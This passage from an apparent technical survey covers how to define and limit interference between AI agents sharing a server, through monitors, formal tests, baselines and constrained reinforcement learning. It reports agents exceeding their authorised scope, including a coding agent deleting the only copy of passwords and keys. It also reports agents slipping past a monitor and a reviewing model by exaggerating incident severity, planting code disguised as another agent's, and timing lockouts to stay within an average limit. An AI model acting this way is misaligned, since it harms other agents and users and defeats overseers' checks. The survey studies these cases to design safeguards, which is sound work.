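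This last limit applies to outside enforcement in general, because an enforcer can act only on what it observes. In Kanchi's experiment, an agent could still delay its rival by exaggerating the severity of its own incident to move ahead in the queue. The monitor allowed this because the agent was changing only its own record. A second safeguard, a language model that reviewed each action, also allowed it, and in one run with that safeguard the exaggeration made the other agent miss its deadline. In a separate demonstration, the reviewing model blocked a change that would have helped the other agent, because it checked whose incident the action named, not what the action would do.

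Chen and colleagues limit their guarantee to actions that pass through the enforcement point, so an agent that reaches the server by another route is not covered. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could learn to stay just below fixed thresholds.

### Combining inside and outside limits

Since each kind of limit can fail, a designer can use both. Donnat calls this redundant safety in *Governing AI Economic Agency*. The principal limits what its agent may do, and whoever controls access to markets, computers or payment systems sets separate conditions. In Donnat's example, a start-up allows its trading agent to buy and sell only shares, within limits on the size of its positions, and the trading platform enforces its own limits. If the agent devises a strategy using derivatives, it has neither the start-up's permission nor the market access to carry it out.

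The protection can wear away without anyone deciding to remove it. In Donnat's example, competition leads the start-up to drop its position limits and allow derivatives. The outside rules contain the risk until regulators let automated systems enter into binding contracts and clearing houses start accepting their trades. Each change looks reasonable to whoever makes it, but together they let the agent take on obligations faster than people can supervise. Donnat would therefore tighten the conditions for access as an agent gains independence. He acknowledges, however, that agents may misrepresent how they are set up and that nobody has yet worked out a full system of enforcement.

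A second limit adds less protection if it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose A's training prevents nine out of ten attempts at interference, and the server's enforcement point catches 19 out of 20 of the rest. If the failures are independent, one attempt in 200 succeeds. But if A exaggerates the urgency of its own jobs, and the enforcement point checks only whose files an action touches, A's training is the only protection and one attempt in ten succeeds. If A's designers also defined interference only by whose files an action touches, A has not learned to avoid exaggeration, and neither limit protects B.

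## What counts as interference between agents

A limit on interference needs a test for which actions count, whether a designer trains the limit into the agents or an operator enforces it. Computer security, AI safety and political philosophy offer several tests, which disagree even about ordinary events on a shared server. Consider five things agent A might do:

- A kills one of B's running jobs, and B loses the work.
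- A takes the last free memory. B has no use for it that day.
- A changes a setting in a file that both agents may edit, which slows B's jobs. B could change it back at once but doesn't notice until evening.
- A offers a lower price, and a customer who used to send B orders through the server signs a one-year contract with A.
- A finds a bug in B's code and repairs it without asking.

### What B can observe

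The oldest of these tests concerns information. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed that one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. For A and B, the test is:

> for every sequence of commands w,
>
> what B sees after w = what B sees after w with A's commands deleted.

If A creates a file and the file appears when B lists the folder, A has interfered with B. In Goguen and Meseguer's example, the commands that create, change or delete a certain file do not interfere with a particular user. If the file did not exist at the start, the system will always report to that user that it doesn't exist, whatever anyone has done to it since.

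Nobody can try every sequence of commands, but three conditions on single steps are enough, as Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, explains:

1. If two states of the system look the same to B, they give B the same outputs.
2. If two states look the same to B, they still look the same after any one action.
3. No action by A changes how the state looks to B.

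A shared server will rarely meet the third condition, because even a slightly longer queue is visible to B. Rushby's main subject is a looser rule that allows influence, but only through named channels. In an encryption device, for example, the body of a message may reach the network only through the encryption unit, and the address only through a bypass. An operator could similarly let A affect B only through the scheduler that allocates memory and processor time. Checking such a rule requires looking at what happens after A's action, because the action is allowed to affect B only if the scheduler acts in between.

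Research on language-model agents needs a similar restriction, since agents that talk to each other always change each other's behaviour. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, counts changed behaviour as a failure only if a study identifies a protected objective or an allowed course of action and shows that the interaction caused an unauthorised departure from it.

Such agents are also too unpredictable for the original proof method. *PACE* (2026), which describes a defence for tool-using agents, uses a probabilistic version of noninterference as a standard but does not claim to meet it. The same tool description can lead an agent to behave differently in every new context, and no audit of the description can list all those contexts.

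### What B controls

A test based on permissions ignores what B sees and asks whose property changed. Kanchi counts a violation when three things are true:

An action counts as interference when the system permits it, the resource is not assigned to the acting agent, and the action changes the state of something that belongs to the other agent.

A written record determines who owns what, and the test for interference does not involve guessing at intent. Kanchi compares a violation to an engineer with access to a company's live systems restarting another team's service without being asked. The restart is unauthorised even though nothing blocked it.

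Two other definitions from 2026 apply the same idea to an agent working alone for a user. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) calls unauthorised changes collateral damage:

> collateral damage = changes the agent made, minus those the user authorised, minus routine bookkeeping.

If a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series and the agent also cancels the rest, the extra cancellations are collateral damage. The paper tested 11 models on 201 office tasks and found collateral damage in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous requests, where any change the agent made before asking for clarification counted as collateral damage. The definition depends on whether the agent exceeded its authorisation, regardless of how much harm followed.

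Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, add a rule about reading:

> an action is overeager if it is outside the authorised scope AND it either changes something or reads something sensitive.

Sensitive items include login keys and the history of typed commands. In one test, a user asked Claude Code to tidy a folder, and it deleted everything inside, including the only copy of some passwords and keys for a live system. Claude Code never overstepped when prompts stated what it was allowed to touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs when Qu and colleagues removed only that statement. If interference is defined by authorised scope, avoiding it therefore requires an agent to work out the scope and stay within it. A prompt that states the scope tests only the second ability.

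Neither definition would protect B from a hostile company, because both take authorisation from the acting agent's own user. If A's company told A to lock B out, the lockout would count as authorised. When agents have different principals, the record of who controls what has to come from B or the operator, as it does in Kanchi's experiments.

### What B could do, and how B fares

B can lose something without anyone touching its property. One way to measure this is by what B could still achieve:

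> loss of options = sum over B's possible goals of
>
> max(0, best B could do if A did nothing − best B can do after A acts).

Suppose B could pursue three goals: running a large job (worth 10), answering queries (worth 5), and backing up files (worth 5). If A takes the last free memory, B can no longer run the large job and the loss is 10, even if B had no plans to run it.

This formula adapts attainable utility preservation, the method that Turner later extended to several principals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the original version, in which an agent maximises

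> reward − λ × (Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(baseline)|) / (Σ Qᵢ(baseline)).

Each Qᵢ is the most the agent could achieve on another goal i after either the action or a baseline, which is usually doing nothing. λ sets how much a change counts. If we use B's three goals instead of the agent's own, taking the memory changes the Qᵢ values by 10 out of a total of 20, so the penalty is 0.5λ. If the memory is worth 1 to A, A takes it when λ is 1 but leaves it when λ is 3. A hard constraint would require the loss to be zero.

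The adaptation changes Turner's version in two ways. It measures what B could achieve, instead of what the acting agent could achieve, so that it can protect B. It also penalises only losses, whereas Turner's version penalises gains too. If A's repair raises the value of answering queries from 5 to 8, the original formula penalises A for a change of 3, while the one-sided version applies no penalty.

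A related measure, relative reachability, penalises actions that leave an agent less able to reach certain states. Empowerment also measures an agent's options, by how much its choices can affect what it later observes. Killing B's process lowers B's empowerment because B's commands to it no longer have any effect.

A test of counterfactual worsening looks at what B actually gets:

> A interferes if B's payoff after A acts is lower than B's payoff under the baseline.

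The two tests differ because the options test assumes that B makes the best use of whatever remains. After A edited the shared file, B could have restored the setting at once, so it lost no options. But B didn't notice until evening, so it was worse off that day. In the memory case, B lost an option but was no worse off, because it would not have used that option.

### The boundary around an agent

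Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* tries to define an agent's boundary without relying on a record of ownership. It divides the world into the agent's inside, its inputs, its outputs and the environment. The environment should affect the inside only through the inputs, and the inside should affect the environment only through the outputs. Critch measures a breach of the first rule, which he calls infiltration, as

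> I(insideₜ₊₁, outputsₜ₊₁ ; environmentₜ | insideₜ, outputsₜ, inputsₜ),

combined over time, for example by averaging. This is the information that the environment gives about the agent's next inside state and next outputs, beyond what the agent's own present state already gives. If A flips a bit in B's memory whenever a fair coin lands heads, infiltration is one bit at that step. A second quantity, exfiltration, measures information that leaks out of the inside without passing through the outputs. It would register A reading B's private memory, which Kanchi's test ignores because nothing changes.

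Crossing a boundary does not always violate it. In Critch's example, two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes to exchange DNA. As long as Bailey's own decision process led Bailey to open up, Alex has not violated Bailey's boundary. Similarly, A could send B a repair, which B could review and install.

Critch describes a boundary as an approximate directed Markov blanket. In a graph of how variables depend on each other, a Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes the inside and the outside statistically independent once their values are known. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski objected in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, with an argument he credits to Sam Eisenstat:

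1. In a physical model of the world, each variable describes a particular place at a particular time.
2. Agents move in response to what they observe.
3. No fixed set of places will therefore always contain the whole agent and nothing else.
4. A modeller could add variables that follow the agent around, but would first have to know what the agent is, which the blanket was meant to reveal.

Demski later withdrew part of this, because it assumed that the blanket had to fit neatly into a causal model. Another researcher had replied that a blanket need not be a fixed set of variables in the graph, because any random variable will do if it makes the inside and the outside independent. Demski accepted that such a variable could be something like the temperature of a person's skin, wherever that person goes. But he answered that it may no longer distinguish inputs from outputs, as Critch needs it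 to. In *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, he said he would like a mathematical definition of "trying not to violate another agent's boundary". He knew of no framework that provides one, but saw no fundamental reason why one couldn't exist.

If the boundary around B is a fixed set of memory addresses on a server, it no longer covers B once B's process moves to another machine. A boundary defined as whatever memory the operating system has assigned to B would move with the process, but this definition relies on a record of assignments, as the permissions test does.

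The formula can also miss an attack that is certain to happen. If A is sure to kill B's process at noon, the killing carries no information, so infiltration can be zero. To detect such an attack, the designer has to compare histories in which it happens with histories in which it does not. The result also depends on where the designer draws B's boundary. If B's account counts as one of its outputs, a lockout violates the boundary. If only B's running process counts, a lockout may leave the boundary intact while making B useless to its company.

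### Where the tests disagree

The table shows the results of all five tests, with options and outcomes compared to what they would be if A did nothing. "Yes" means the action counts as interference.

| | Observation | Permissions | Options | Worse outcome | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing B's process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Taking the last free memory | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
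| Editing the shared file | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Winning B's customer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repairing B's bug | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Only the killing counts as interference under every test. The observation test counts everything, since B can check the free memory, read the file, see that orders have stopped and notice that its code has changed. Without exceptions for certain channels, it would forbid the agents from sharing a server.

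Taking free memory passes the permissions test because the memory belongs to nobody. It also passes the boundary test, because the memory lies outside B's boundary and B learns that it is gone from a refused request, which is an ordinary input. Editing the shared file passes both tests too, since A is allowed to edit it and B reads it as an input.

The options and outcome tests treat ordinary competition as interference, because B would have kept the customer if A had done nothing. A hard ban based on either test would therefore stop A from ever cutting its prices, which is a serious defect. The permissions and boundary tests allow the competition, but they forbid the repair even though B gains from it. That result is defensible, because A may be wrong about what is a bug, and B may have other code that depends on it.

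The choice of test also settles the main dispute on the server. When A rewrites B's files as part of the (7, 5) deal, B gets 5 instead of the 2 it would earn alone. The rewriting is therefore not interference under the outcome test, nor under the options test if B has good backups. Under either test, the ban would not apply to the rewriting, so the companies would no longer lose 2 because of it. Under the permissions test, the rewriting is interference and the ban applies, as the earlier calculations assumed.

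### Choosing a baseline

Whether A's action counts as interference with B's options or outcomes depends on the situation the designer compares it to. Suppose the server has 16 gigabytes of memory. The operator's rules entitle each agent to 8, but until now A has used 10 and left B with 6.

| Baseline | B's memory under the baseline | Most that A may take |
|---|---|---|
| A does nothing | 16 | 0 |
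| Past behaviour continues | 6 | 10 |
| Each agent gets its entitlement | 8 | 8 |

If A now takes 9 gigabytes, it interferes by the first and third baselines but not by the second. Under an inaction baseline, A may not use any memory, because B could have had every gigabyte that A takes. A past-behaviour baseline favours whichever agent took more before the rule existed. An entitlement baseline avoids both results, but only because the operator has already decided how much each agent should have, so the test adds little to the permissions test with a quota for each agent.

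The baseline also determines whether stopping something can count as interference. Suppose A has been restarting B's crashed jobs as a favour and then stops. If the baseline is A doing nothing, B has lost nothing. If it is the past, B is worse off. If it is what B is entitled to, the answer depends on whether A had promised to continue. The objection to davidad's plan about an AI that runs the whole economy and then stops also depends on the choice of baseline. Using past behaviour as the baseline would forbid the AI to stop, but would also make every favour a permanent duty.

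Even "doing nothing" can be ambiguous. If A stops halfway through moving a shared database, both agents may lose access to it. Overman and Bayati therefore let the designer choose another safe default, such as the action that does the least harm on some known measure. The starting point of the comparison also matters. If A repaired B's bug this morning, and the designer penalises every difference from a world in which A had done nothing all day, A can lower its penalty by putting the bug back.

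Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, deals with this choice by writing the baseline into a contract. Chen wants to charge agents an insurance premium for each risky action, so the contract has to define a side effect precisely. An action has one if it meets two conditions:

- it changes the likely future of something on an agreed list, such as a database, a bank ledger or a permission, compared with doing nothing;
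- the agent cannot undo the change by itself, freely and at once, within agreed limits on time and cost.

The premium depends on how much riskier the action is than a safe default. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for paying an invoice is preparing a payment for approval. The contract fixes these defaults in advance. If the company that runs the agent could change them after seeing the premium, it could choose a very risky default that makes almost any action look safe. Likewise, if A could choose its own baseline for memory, it would compare taking 9 gigabytes with taking all 16.

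### Power that an agent never uses

Suppose A has an administrator's password and could lock B out at any time, but never does. A does not interfere with B under any of the five tests. Republican political philosophers, notably Philip Pettit, would object that B is still not free. They define freedom as the absence of domination, meaning that nobody has unchecked power to interfere with you. Their standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master might never give an unwelcome order, but the slave still has to stay in his favour.

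One way to express this is to ask how badly A could treat B if it chose to:

> B's guaranteed payoff = the lowest payoff to B over everything A could do without being stopped.

If neither agent can lock the other out, B is guaranteed the 2 it earns by working separately, but if A has the password, B is guaranteed nothing. This power can affect a bargain even if A never uses it. When only A can threaten a lockout, B's share of the 10 falls from 4 to 3.5.

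A defender of the layered design can reply that the threat disappears once A's training rules out lockouts and B knows this. But B then depends on A's company not retraining A. The objection also shows a limit of requiring N₁(π) = 0. N₁(π) counts interference under the policy A follows, whereas domination depends on the policies A could follow instead. A designer who cares about domination therefore has to restrict what A is able to do.

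That standard is very demanding if taken strictly. Kanchi argues that no organisation can reissue its permissions for every task, so agents will go on holding far more power than their work requires. A monitor that blocks unassigned actions would take that power away from A but give it to whoever runs the monitor. Somebody will always be able to switch off the server, but republicans object to power only when it is unchecked. They can therefore accept a monitor if the agents' companies can check its operator, for example by inspecting the operator's rules and appealing against its decisions.

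### What a usable definition needs

An operator can enforce a definition only if it can observe violations. Kanchi's test needs only a record of ownership and a log of actions, and a program can apply it without consulting a language model. The observation test is harder to apply because it compares the actual run with a hypothetical one in which A did not act. The options test requires calculating the best that B could do for each of its goals, which is usually impossible on a real server. Overman and Bayati avoid that calculation by having several overseers, such as smaller models, score each action and the safe default. The penalty is the total difference between the scores, so it reflects what the overseers detect, which may differ from what B loses.

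The definition must also attribute each violation to one agent. In Anthropic's overloaded job queue, deleting one agent's requests would probably have left the queue just as full, so testing each agent individually might have found no interference. Goguen and Meseguer's test can show that a group interfered, because it can delete all the group's commands at once, but it doesn't show which members were responsible. A quota does, because each agent's use can be checked against its own share.

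Attribution can fail in other ways too. In another of Anthropic's experiments, some agents planted malicious code disguised as another agent's, so the log has to record a verified account and not just a self-reported name. Kanchi warns of "attribution laundering", in which an insider who controls the list of actions an agent sees uses it to steer the agent into harming a rival. The log then shows only the agent's own decision. Qu and colleagues found that the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs depending on the coding product that used it, so a company should answer for the whole product it deploys.

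Finally, agents should not be able to satisfy the definition while defeating its purpose. Rushby observed in 1992 that a system can satisfy access-control rules and still be obviously insecure. An agent can split a forbidden action into small permitted ones, as when A opens all twenty sessions on the server one at a time. Chen proposes charging for the total an agent has accumulated. If holding n sessions costs n², the first session costs 1, the second costs 3 and the twentieth costs 39, for a total of 400, the same as opening all twenty at once. But if A opens ten sessions and gets another agent to open the other ten, they pay only 100 each. Chen acknowledges that the result holds only within one account and recommends combining the holdings of agents under common control.

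Agents can also harm a rival by misusing something of their own, like the agents in Kanchi's experiment that exaggerated how serious their incidents were. Kanchi could measure the exaggeration because each incident's correct severity was fixed in advance. A real operator would need a similar standard for urgent jobs.

For the server, a definition that meets most of these needs would be:

Agent A interferes with agent B if a recorded action by A, or by another agent under the same control, changes something assigned to B, takes more of a shared resource than A's quota allows, or gives the scheduler false information that causes B to lose a resource.

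Under this definition, A interferes with B if it locks B out, rewrites B's files or kills B's process. A may still win the customer and edit the shared file, and it may use memory up to its quota. Persuasion doesn't count as interference, because a message that changes B's mind doesn't alter anything the operator has assigned. A also may not make repairs that nobody asked for, unless B's company can give permission.

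## Limits that hold on average and limits that always hold

A definition of interference specifies which actions count, but not how reliably agents must avoid them. The condition N₁(π) = 0 is stricter than most learning methods can enforce, so researchers usually train agents to keep their average interference below a small positive number instead. An agent can meet that limit and still lock a rival out when doing so benefits it most.

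### Five kinds of limit

Let cₜ be A's interference at step t, and let C be the total over a run. E stands for the average over many runs, and P stands for a probability.

| Limit | Condition | Example on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ d | A locks B out at most 0.05 times per run on average |
| Chance | P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε | At most 5% of runs contain a lockout |
| Per state | g(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step | At every moment, B has at least one free session |
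| Almost sure | P(C ≤ b) = 1 | In every run, A delays B by no more than 60 minutes in total |
| Anytime | P(c₁ + … + cₜ ≤ b for every t) = 1 | At no point in any run does the total delay exceed 60 minutes |

In the per-state limit, the function g is positive in forbidden states. The last two limits differ only if costs can be negative. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car that must not run out of fuel. Refuelling counts as a negative cost, but the car cannot drive on fuel it will buy later, so the limit must hold at every point on the route.

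If interference is never negative and the limit is zero, the expected-cost and almost-sure limits are the same, because any interference that occurs with positive probability raises the average above zero. The choice between them matters once a designer sets the limit above zero.

### What an average limit allows

Suppose the operator limits A to 0.05 lockouts per run on average. In 5% of runs, A can win a contract that needs the whole server, and locking B out would gain A 20. A can lock B out in only those runs and stay within the limit, for an average gain of 0.05 × 20 = 1. An average limit therefore lets A save its lockouts for the runs where they gain it most. A 5% limit on the probability of a lockout would allow the same lockouts, but an almost-sure limit of zero would forbid them all.

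An average limit also lets threats change the disagreement point. If talks fail in no more than 5% of runs, the agents can lock each other out after every failure and still meet the limit. Both can therefore threaten lockouts again, and the split returns from (6, 4) to (5, 5).

Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) show in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* how an average violation rate can hide a high rate in one situation. A planner tolerates violations in 5% of decisions and faces two equally likely situations. A risky plan earns 1.0 and violates a limit 60% of the time. A cautious plan earns 0.8 and is always safe in the first situation, but violates a limit 10% of the time in the second. Deferring the decision earns 0.3 and violates nothing.

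| What the planner does about the 5% | Best choice | Average reward | Violations in the worse situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Risky plan in both | 1.00 | 60% |
| Applies it to the average | Cautious plan in both | 0.80 | 10% |
| Applies it to each situation | Cautious plan in the first, deferral in the second | 0.55 | 0% |
| Applies it to each, but cannot show that the cautious plan is safe | Deferral in both | 0.30 | 0% |

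Bagci and colleagues then trained policies to plan simulated air strikes under limits such as the survival of crewed aircraft. A method that limited the average violation rate could meet its budget and still, in one of the five scenarios, break the limits almost four times as often as allowed. Another method chose only among plans that a calibrated risk model had certified. It was the only method whose estimated violation rate stayed within 5% in every scenario, and it scored about as well as the best of the other constrained methods.

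An average over rivals can likewise hide interference that falls entirely on one of them. If A shares servers with 20 rivals in turn, it can always lock out one of them and never the other 19, for an average lockout rate of 0.05. An operator who wants to protect B needs a separate limit on A's interference with B.

### What a zero limit forbids

Accidents create the opposite problem. Suppose each step of A's work has a 0.001 chance of corrupting one of B's files. The chance of completing 1,000 steps without an accident is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so A interferes with B in about 63% of runs. An almost-sure limit of zero would therefore prevent A from doing any work. A 5% limit on the chance of interference would let A take 51 steps, about a twentieth of its work.

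Testing alone also cannot show that a plan meets a limit of zero, because no number of trials without a violation rules out a rare one. Bagci and colleagues calculate that it takes at least 59 such trials to show, with 95% confidence, that a plan violates a limit no more than 5% of the time. By the same calculation, showing a rate of no more than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. A learner that avoids everything risky may never collect enough trials. It then always defers, like the planner in the last row of the table, and no one can tell from its perfect record whether it missed a permitted plan or none existed.

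### Turning a limit into a price

The standard way to enforce an expected-cost limit is the Lagrangian method, which puts a price on cost and lets training find the price. The price is a Lagrange multiplier, β, and the agents maximise

> average reward − β × (average cost − d).

Training repeats these steps:

1. Improve the policy, counting each unit of cost as a loss of β.
2. Run the policy and measure its cost, C.
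3. Change the price to β + α(C − d), or to zero if that would be negative.

The step size α sets how fast the price moves. The price rises when the cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it.

Suppose that a lockout would gain A 20 in 5% of runs, as before, and 2.2 in another 50%. With the penalty at zero, A locks B out in 55% of runs, which exceeds the limit of 0.05 by 0.5. If α is 1, the penalty rises by 0.5 per round and reaches 2.5 after five rounds. This exceeds the gain of 2.2, so A stops making those lockouts. A still locks B out in the 5% of runs where it gains 20, which exactly meets the limit, so the penalty stays at 2.5.

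If the operator then tightens the limit to 0.03, the excess is 0.02 per round, so the price takes 875 rounds to climb from 2.5 to 20. Once it passes 20, A stops all lockouts, the price starts to fall, and the lockouts soon resume. Over a long period of training, the average lockout rate approaches 0.03. But unless A learns to randomise, any single policy the operator deploys locks B out either in 5% of runs or in none.

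*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) describes such oscillations and violations as a common weakness of Lagrangian methods. It proposes giving the agent a small bonus for staying below the limit, which turns smoothly into a penalty as the agent exceeds it. The bonus levels off well below the limit, because otherwise a robot sent around a pond might keep so far from the water that it never reached its goal. The paper's guarantee holds only if the penalty's weight is at least as large as the optimal Lagrange multiplier, which is usually unknown in advance.

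Methods for teams developed from methods for single agents. Constrained policy optimisation, from 2017, enforces the limit at every update and keeps each new policy close to the last. In 2023 Gu and colleagues extended it to teams as MACPO and also introduced MAPPO-Lagrangian, which subtracts a learned multiple of the quantity being limited from the reward.

### Teams that learn in a simulator

MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian learn only by interacting with the real system, and every interaction can cause the harm that the limit should prevent. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) introduces CA-MAMBA, which needs fewer of these interactions. It learns a simulator that predicts each agent's cost, then trains the agents mostly on simulated episodes. It still sets the price from the cost of real episodes. This matters because the simulator underestimated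 real cost by about a third in the two settings where the researchers measured the difference under the learned price.

In one set of tasks, several agents each controlled some of the joints of a simulated robot. The limit was an average of 25 steps per episode above a speed threshold. The table shows figures for two agents controlling a four-legged robot, averaged over three training runs.

| Interactions | Reward | Cost (limit 25) |
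|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 836 | 0.0 |
| 500,000 | 1,086 | 6.8 |
| 700,000 | 1,614 | 53.1 |
| 800,000 | 1,794 | 82.9 |
| 900,000 | 1,838 | 32.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,836 | 17.4 |

The policy started well within the limit and used the remaining allowance to gain more reward, as a Lagrangian method normally does. Its cost then rose to 83, more than three times the limit, before falling. Between 800,000 and a million interactions, the cost fell by four fifths while the reward hardly changed, so the robot did not need most of those violations to perform well.

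After a million interactions, the two older methods had costs close to zero but earned less than a quarter of the reward, because their robots had not yet learned to move quickly. A low rate of lockouts on the server early in training could likewise mean only that the agents had not yet learned how to benefit from lockouts.

In the other set of tasks, agents fought battles in the video game StarCraft. Casualties included the units they lost, plus any survivors if enemies remained at the end. After 100,000 interactions, CA-MAMBA had fewer casualties than both older methods in 23 of 24 combinations of battle and limit. But it met none of the zero-casualty limits and only 5 of the 12 others.

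To find out why, Shmueli and Shperberg tried different prices in a battle of eight units against eight. A price of 1 gave cost and reward equal weight.

| Price | Cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Learned (reached 0.54) | 2.05 | 95% |
| 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

The learned penalty weight had risen too slowly. At a weight of 5, the agents avoided combat until time ran out, which incurred the full cost of 8. Under a limit of zero, a learned weight can never fall, because the cost is never below the limit. On a server where accidents are unavoidable, it would keep rising until the agents stopped working.

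Shmueli and Shperberg also prove a guarantee that follows from the way the price changes. Each round adds at least α(C − d) to the price, so over K rounds

> average excess over the limit ≤ (final price − starting price) / (αK).

In the first lockout example, the price is still 2.5 after 1,000 rounds, so the average excess is at most 0.0025. All of the excess comes from the first five rounds, when A locked B out in more than half of its runs. The guarantee therefore does little to limit violations in any particular run, and Shmueli and Shperberg recommend adding a shield where even one violation is unacceptable. Their method also built up more cost above the limit than MACPO did over its first million interactions on the four-legged robot.

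Every agent in these experiments had the same team cost, so the experiments do not test the kind of limit the server needs, which protects one agent from another.

### When no price enforces the limit

For any penalty rate on exceeding the limit, the agents' best score is an upper bound on the reward they can get within the limit. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and the highest reward they can get within the limit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the gap is zero for a single agent, so at the right penalty rate the agent's best score equals the highest reward it can get within the limit.

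In a team, however, a duality gap can appear when agents choose their actions independently. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) prove this in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and construct an example in which the gap is ¾.

In a simpler case, the server's memory has room for only one large job, and a run is worth 1 if exactly one agent starts such a job and 0 otherwise. Each agent's quota lets it start one in at most half of all runs. If the two agents share a coin flip, they can use it to decide who starts the job, and every run is worth 1. If each decides independently, a run is worth at most ½ on average, which they reach by each starting a job with probability ½.

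Prices do not help the independent agents. If one agent's price for starting a job is lower than the other's, the best plan is for that agent to start one in every run, which breaks its quota. At equal prices below 1, it is equally good for either agent to do this, and either choice breaks a quota. The lowest bound that prices can give is 1, so the gap is ½.

Chen and colleagues show that the gap also affects compliance with the limit. Their bound on violations under Lagrangian training contains a term proportional to the gap, and further training does not reduce that term. In one of their examples, the Lagrangian method always produces a policy that breaks the limit, while a method without Lagrange multipliers finds the best permitted policy. In another, the results are reversed.

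*Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves that a team has no gap if its set of policies is convex, meaning that any mixture of two available policies is also available. Independent learners lack these mixtures, but agents that bargain can create them by agreeing on a shared coin flip, so the negotiation in the layered design can close the gap.

Gaps also occur outside cooperative teams. Chen and colleagues credit earlier research with a similar result for a class of games between competing agents. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) finds a gap even for a single agent if it is unsure how its environment will respond and has to prepare for the worst case. In that paper's example, removing the uncertainty closes the gap.

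### Limiting the chance of a bad run

A designer who worries about rare disasters can limit how often they happen. The simplest way is to score each run 1 if its cost exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, and keep the average score below ε. But if ε is one in 1,000, most batches of 100 runs will contain no violation, so the agent has little to learn from.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the mean cost μ and its standard deviation σ, which every run helps to estimate. Their condition is

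> (1/ε − 1) × σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)², with μ no greater than ℓ.

This condition guarantees that the cost exceeds ℓ with probability at most ε, whatever the shape of the distribution. Suppose A delays B by 2 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 1 minute, and ε is 5%. The left side is 19, so the limit must be at least √19, or about 4.4 minutes, above the mean, which is 6.4 minutes in total. If the delays followed a bell curve, a limit of 3.65 minutes would be enough, so the condition rejects many policies that would have been safe.

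In three simulated environments, the method was the only one tested that reliably met its chance limit throughout training. But a chance limit does not restrict how bad the exceptions are. If A may exceed its delay limit in 5% of runs, it could delay B by an hour or a week in those runs. A stricter alternative limits the average delay across the worst 5% of runs.

### Keeping track of the remaining budget

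To stay within a budget in every run, an agent has to know how much is left. Suppose A may delay B by 10 minutes in total. A's first job delays B by either 0 or 10 minutes, with equal probability. A can then run a second job, which is worth 5 and always delays B by 10 minutes. If A keeps track of the delay, it can run the second job half the time and gain 2.5 on average. If it doesn't, it can never safely run the second job. McMahan and Zhu prove that the loss from not keeping track can be arbitrarily large, even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps.

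They turn the budget into part of the agent's situation:

1. Add the cost so far to the description of the state, starting from zero.
2. In each state, keep only the actions whose largest possible cost fits the remaining budget.
3. Follow every possible result of those actions to find the states that can come next.
4. Solve the new problem with any standard learning method, which no longer needs a separate constraint.

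Tightening an average limit does not give a designer the same result as imposing a limit that always holds. McMahan and Zhu show that the best policies under average or chance limits can exceed an anytime budget by an arbitrarily large amount. If the designer shrinks the average or chance budget until the policies stay within the anytime budget, those policies may perform arbitrarily badly.

The drawback is that finding the best policy under an anytime budget is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. McMahan and Zhu prove this with the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items without exceeding a total weight. If each step offers one item, with its value as the reward and its weight counted against the budget, finding the best policy solves the knapsack problem. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that meets them all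 is NP-hard.

A slight change in the budget can also make the best achievable payoff jump. With a budget of 10 minutes, A is allowed to run a job that delays B by 10 minutes, but with a budget of 9.99 minutes it isn't.

The practical answer is to allow a small overspend, ε. *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) rounds each cost down to a multiple of ε/H, where H is the number of steps, so the rounding errors add up to at most ε. For 1,000 steps, a budget of 60 minutes and an overspend of 1 minute, the program rounds to thousandths of a minute and tracks about 60,000 possible totals. If two agents each have such a budget, it may have to track up to 3.6 billion pairs of totals. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) extends this kind of approximation to almost-sure, chance and expected-cost limits, and shows that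 no fast method can give a better guarantee unless P = NP.

A limit of exactly zero avoids this difficulty. If interference is never negative, the only permitted total is zero, so there is nothing to track. Budgets for quantities that vary, such as minutes of delay, are harder.

### Budgets for several agents

McMahan also defines an equilibrium for agents with anytime budgets. It is a joint policy that keeps every agent within its budget, and no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone without breaking a budget. If the agents can coordinate their choices, such an equilibrium exists whenever some joint policy meets all the budgets.

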